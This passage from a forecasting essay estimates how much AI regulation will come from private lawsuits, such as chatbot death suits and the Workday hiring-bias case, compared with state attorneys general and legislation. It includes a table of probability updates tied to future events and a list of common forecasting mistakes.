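Families filed about 13 death suits in the ten months after the Raines sued. If the annual number grew at 56.5% a year, the rate in the earlier projections, they would file about 360 from 2027 to 2031. Reaching 500 would take growth of about 70% a year. Growth could be that fast if the cases become a mass tort, in which thousands of people bring similar claims. The Tech Justice Law Project's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) raised that possibility after seven families and users sued OpenAI.

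### Events that should change the forecast

According to Harvard Kennedy School, the psychologist Philip Tetlock warns that people predict poorly and then put great confidence in the explanations they construct afterwards. Writing down the size of each update in advance makes it harder to rely on such explanations. The last two columns below show where the 25% for private suits, as compared with other legal sources, should move.

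| Date | Event | Where to check | Chance | If it happens | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A judge blocks Colorado's new law | Federal court records | 40% | 27% | 24% |
| After 9 March 2027 | Judge Lin certifies the main Workday classes | Federal court records | 45% | 30% | 21% |
| January 2028 | Colorado reports 20 or more warnings to companies | Attorney general's report to legislators | 20% | 21% | 26% |
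| End of 2028 | OpenAI accepts a consent judgment that limits ChatGPT | State attorneys general | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| End of 2028 | A jury awards $50 million or more against a chatbot company | AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker | 30% | 29% | 23% |
| End of 2028 | A large vendor changes its hiring or credit software worldwide and cites European rules | Company statements | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| End of 2029 | An appeals court holds that free speech protects chatbot output | Appeals court opinions | 25% | 20% | 27% |
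| End of 2036 | Congress bars most claims against AI developers | Text of federal statutes | 20% | 12% | 28% |

In each row, the probabilities that would follow from the two possible results, weighted by the chance of each result, have to average about 25%, the current estimate. For Workday, 0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 21% ≈ 25%. If the average were higher, the forecaster would already expect to raise the estimate and should do so now.

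The date of the Colorado ruling is uncertain. The attorney general must write rules by 1 January 2027, and xAI then has 28 days to ask for an injunction, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The state's reports on enforcement will be useful, but the law guarantees only two, in January 2028 and January 2029, because the reporting duty expires on 1 January 2030 along with the companies' right to a warning.

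### Four common mistakes

Some forecasters count filings as outcomes, so their estimates rise with every new complaint. AI Law Wiki's 168 federal cases would produce about six required changes if all of them were group suits over automated decisions, and most aren't. People also mistake early rulings for outcomes. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) treats the judge's refusal to dismiss claims as a warning to employers, but the ruling only allowed the case to continue. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing read the March 2026 order after finding that the coverage didn't make sense to her. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, she summarizes its effect as "not much, carry on".

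A headline settlement can distort the estimate for an ordinary company, as when a forecast uses Fitzpatrick's $54.7 million average for all class settlements instead of the $15 million figure for employment cases. That would raise the expected cost of a group suit from $3.7 million to about $8.4 million, and the cost comparison for the hiring tool would then favour private suits far too strongly.

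A forecaster would make the largest error on chatbots by ignoring attorneys general and crediting private lawsuits with the changes at Meta and the limits on cigarette marketing. If both counted as private successes, private suits would have come first in three of the five product waves. Laplace's rule would then give 57% instead of 29%, and the combined estimate for chatbots would rise from 23% to 35%.

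The last mistake is to assume that present law will stay in place. Setting the first condition to 100% in every sector raises the central estimate only from 25% to 27%. The assumption matters more for the range, because a liability shield could halve the estimate. Biometric suits in Illinois dropped after legislators limited damages, which shows how quickly a trend can change. New rules may not last either. Colorado, for example, repealed its first AI act.
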